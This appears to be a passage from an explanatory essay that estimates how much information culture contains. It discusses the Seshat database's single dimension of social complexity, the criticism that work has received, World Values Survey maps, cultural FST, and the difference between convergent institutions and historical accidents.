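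Recordings also contain detail that may not matter. Smith calculated that someone who talks for five hours a day for 70 years produces 10¹³ bits of compressed audio, the same as his estimate for all the world's books. At 150 words a minute, the words alone take up about 7 billion bits, or less than 1 GB. The other 99.9% includes some useful information, such as tone of voice, but also background noise and the exact shape of every sound wave.

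| What the figure measures | Approximate size | What it leaves out or includes unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Hawaiian fishing tools | 6 KB | Leaves out how to make and use them |
| US federal statutes | 15 MB | Leaves out regulations, court decisions and unwritten practice |
| All different books | 8 TB | Includes the same knowledge in many wordings |
| World storage capacity in 2007 | 309 million TB | Includes empty space, copies and noise |
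| World storage capacity in 2020 | 6.7 billion TB | Includes empty space, copies and noise |

### A single dimension of social complexity

The main evidence that societies are simpler than these totals suggest comes from Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological information. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* to compare 414 polities, independent political units ranging from villages to empires. They chose 30 places around the world, three in each of ten regions, and recorded which polity held each place at 100-year intervals. The records run from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE.

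For each polity, research assistants coded 51 variables with the help of historians and archaeologists. Turchin and colleagues combined these into nine characteristics: population, territory, the size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of literature, and money. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these characteristics that varies most across polities. This sum, the first component, accounted for 77.2% of the variation in the nine characteristics. All nine contributed about equally to it, so polities with large populations also tended to have more officials, roads, texts and coins.

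The 77.2% does not refer to the 51 original variables. Two polities could have different kinds of officials and courts but similar scores for government, and the analysis would not show the difference.

A component can also explain most of the variance in a characteristic while supplying only a small share of the bits needed to specify it. If the first component explains 77.2% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is √0.228, or 0.48, of the original. Assuming normal distributions, the information gain is log₂(1/0.48), or about 1.1 bits. Knowing a polity's overall score therefore roughly halves the range in which its population or its level of government is likely to fall. Specifying either one to within a thousandth of its range takes about 10 bits, so the score provides about a tenth of the information needed.

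Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the same relationships hold in different parts of the world. They set aside all the polities in one region, fitted a statistical model to the other nine regions, and used it to predict each characteristic of the excluded polities from the rest of their characteristics. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The overall score was 0.84 for population, 0.59 for writing and record-keeping, and 0.53 for both government and money.

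Results varied widely by region, with a median of 0.91 for North America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. One characteristic in South America scored −24.57, far worse than guessing the average, though the test there included only five polities. The relationships are clearly real but too loose to reconstruct a particular society.

### Critics and later studies

About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the database were missing. Turchin and colleagues estimated each one from the polity's other variables, added random errors to reflect the uncertainty, and repeated this 20 times. Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe questioned the procedure in a 2018 letter and suggested that researchers estimate plausible ranges by hand. Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered in *Reply to Tosh et al* that few of the estimates looked odd and that guesses entered by hand could introduce serious biases. The regional tests also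 support their position, because those tests used only the 203 polities with complete data.

The letter also proposed adding population density as another dimension of complexity. Currie and colleagues objected that a small, simple society can be very densely populated if it lives on a rich source of food. That may justify leaving density out of a measure of complexity, but it also shows that societies differ in ways the measure doesn't capture.

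Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, pointed out that Turchin and colleagues had chosen characteristics one would expect to increase together, which makes a single dominant dimension less surprising. Turchin and colleagues had argued that a choice biased towards particular cultures would have weakened the correlations and made them differ between regions. This argument answers the charge that they favoured Western institutions, but not the concern that they favoured features useful to large states. They themselves mention the marriage rules of the Aranda, an Aboriginal Australian people, as an example of complexity that a study of this kind might not count.

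The second component accounts for only 6% of the variation, but Shin and colleagues also found an important historical pattern in it. Polities tended to grow first in population and territory, then in writing, texts and money, and then in size again. The researchers suggest that a polity without good ways to record and exchange information may be unable to grow beyond a certain size. Upper Egypt was near the first turning point around 3600 BCE, and Iceland around 1000 CE. The middle stage was nearly universal in the Old World but not in the Americas.

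*The two types of society* used the same 51 variables but a different method, sorting societies into clusters, and reports that this largely replicated the earlier findings. Scheidel's *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) reports that Turchin's 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation* extended the analysis to 536 polities, and that the first component explained 79% of the variation. Scheidel regrets that historians have mostly ignored this research, so it has had less scrutiny from specialists than its claims deserve. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of the 127 works it reviewed in the field. It also describes a debate that began in 2026, in which an archaeologist, an economist and a specialist in the origins of states dispute the conclusions Turchin's group draws from Seshat.

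Gary Feinman, an archaeologist and co-author of the 2018 study, also co-wrote *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured how autocratic 31 polities were, some in more than one period, using 27 indicators, such as whether a ruler's palace was more than five times the size of an ordinary house and whether there were open spaces where people could assemble. Athens had a council building, while the Maya city of Tikal had a palace complex with throne rooms. Autocracy was at most weakly related to population, but closely related to how a government raised its money and chose its officials.

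### Maps of values and cultural distance

Researchers have found similarly simple patterns in what people believe. The World Values Survey has questioned people in about 100 countries since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map countries on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. These axes account for about 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. Like the dimensions of personal values, they summarize differences in answers to a short list of questions.

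Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2020) measured the cultural distance between countries with a statistic from genetics, *F*ST. It is the share of all variation that lies between groups and not within them:

*F*ST = (*H*T − *H*S)/*H*T,

where *H*T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers, and *H*S is the average of that chance within each country. Suppose 80% of people in one country answer yes to a question, compared with 40% in another country of the same size. Then *H*T is 0.48, *H*S is 0.40, and *F*ST is 0.17. In bits, learning which country someone comes from reduces the uncertainty about their answer from 0.97 to 0.85, a gain of only 0.12.

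Real differences between neighbouring countries are usually smaller. Adrian Bell and colleagues (2009) found an average *F*ST of 0.08 for survey answers, compared with 0.005 for genes. Neighbouring countries therefore differ much more in culture than in genes, but about 92% of the variation in answers is between people in the same country.

### Why small differences do not make culture small

All these methods measure variation, so they miss whatever every society has in common, such as language, cooking, families, jokes and funerals. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average of each variable. If Seshat had a column for whether a polity had a language, every entry would be "yes", and the column would contribute nothing to the result. One bit could record that answer for all 414 polities, but it wouldn't describe what a language is, and one speaker's knowledge of English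 takes about 1.5 MB.

The database also contains only the information about culture that its compilers entered. At a generous 4 bits each, its 21,000 entries total about 10 KB, covering 414 societies over 10,000 years. The American statutes are 1,500 times as large. A high score for government might indicate that a country has courts and tax collectors, but it doesn't include the text of the country's tax code.

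Writing is a simple example. Suppose half of all polities have writing, so learning whether a particular polity has it takes one bit. If 95% of polities with more than a million people have writing, knowing that a polity is that large reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits. This is a good prediction of whether a polity has writing, but it doesn't cover which script people use.

Matching 26 letters to their 26 sounds would take log₂(26!), or 88 bits, for someone who already knew the letters' shapes and the sounds. Matching 3,000 Chinese characters to 3,000 known meanings would take about 30,000 bits, and describing the characters' shapes would take additional bits. Knowing a polity's size reduces the information needed to answer the first question by 0.7 bits and makes almost no difference to the others.

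### Convergent features and historical accidents

The invention of writing is predictable because large states have similar problems. An official who has to collect taxes from a million people can't remember what each of them owes. Turchin and colleagues note that people invented writing independently in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica. Evolutionary biologists call this pattern convergence, as when birds and bats evolved wings independently. A reasoner who understood the problem might predict the solution, or at least recognise it quickly.

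Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026), in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, used a model of how large groups cooperate to predict that complexity grows with the sixth root of population. A polity with a million times as many people should therefore be only ten times as complex. Data on hundreds of polities fit the prediction. The rule predicts a polity's level of complexity, but not which institutions provide it.

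Even strong tendencies have exceptions. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Advances in archaeology allow us to understand political evolution and social change* notes that the Andes had no text-based writing before the Spanish conquest. The Inca empire had millions of subjects and kept its records on knotted cords. Someone could have correctly predicted that it kept records but wrongly assumed that it used writing.

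Other features are accidents of history. Many shapes could stand for the sound /b/, and a week could have five days or ten. Once people settle on one option, they have a good reason to keep it because everyone else uses it, so such conventions can last for thousands of years.

Accidents can also spread, so an outsider could not necessarily have predicted a feature that many societies share. Nearly all alphabets resemble one another because they were copied, directly or indirectly, from a single script that speakers of a Semitic language developed almost 4,000 years ago. To show that a feature is convergent, researchers need examples from societies that had no contact with one another, which is why the Americas before 1492 are so useful.

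Many institutions combine rules that people could work out by reasoning with details they have to look up. Someone could work out that any country with busy roads needs a rule about which side to drive on, but they would have to look up which side a particular country chose, which is one more bit of information. Most laws leave far more to look up, including tax rates, filing dates, agency names and the exceptions that legislators added to settle old disputes.
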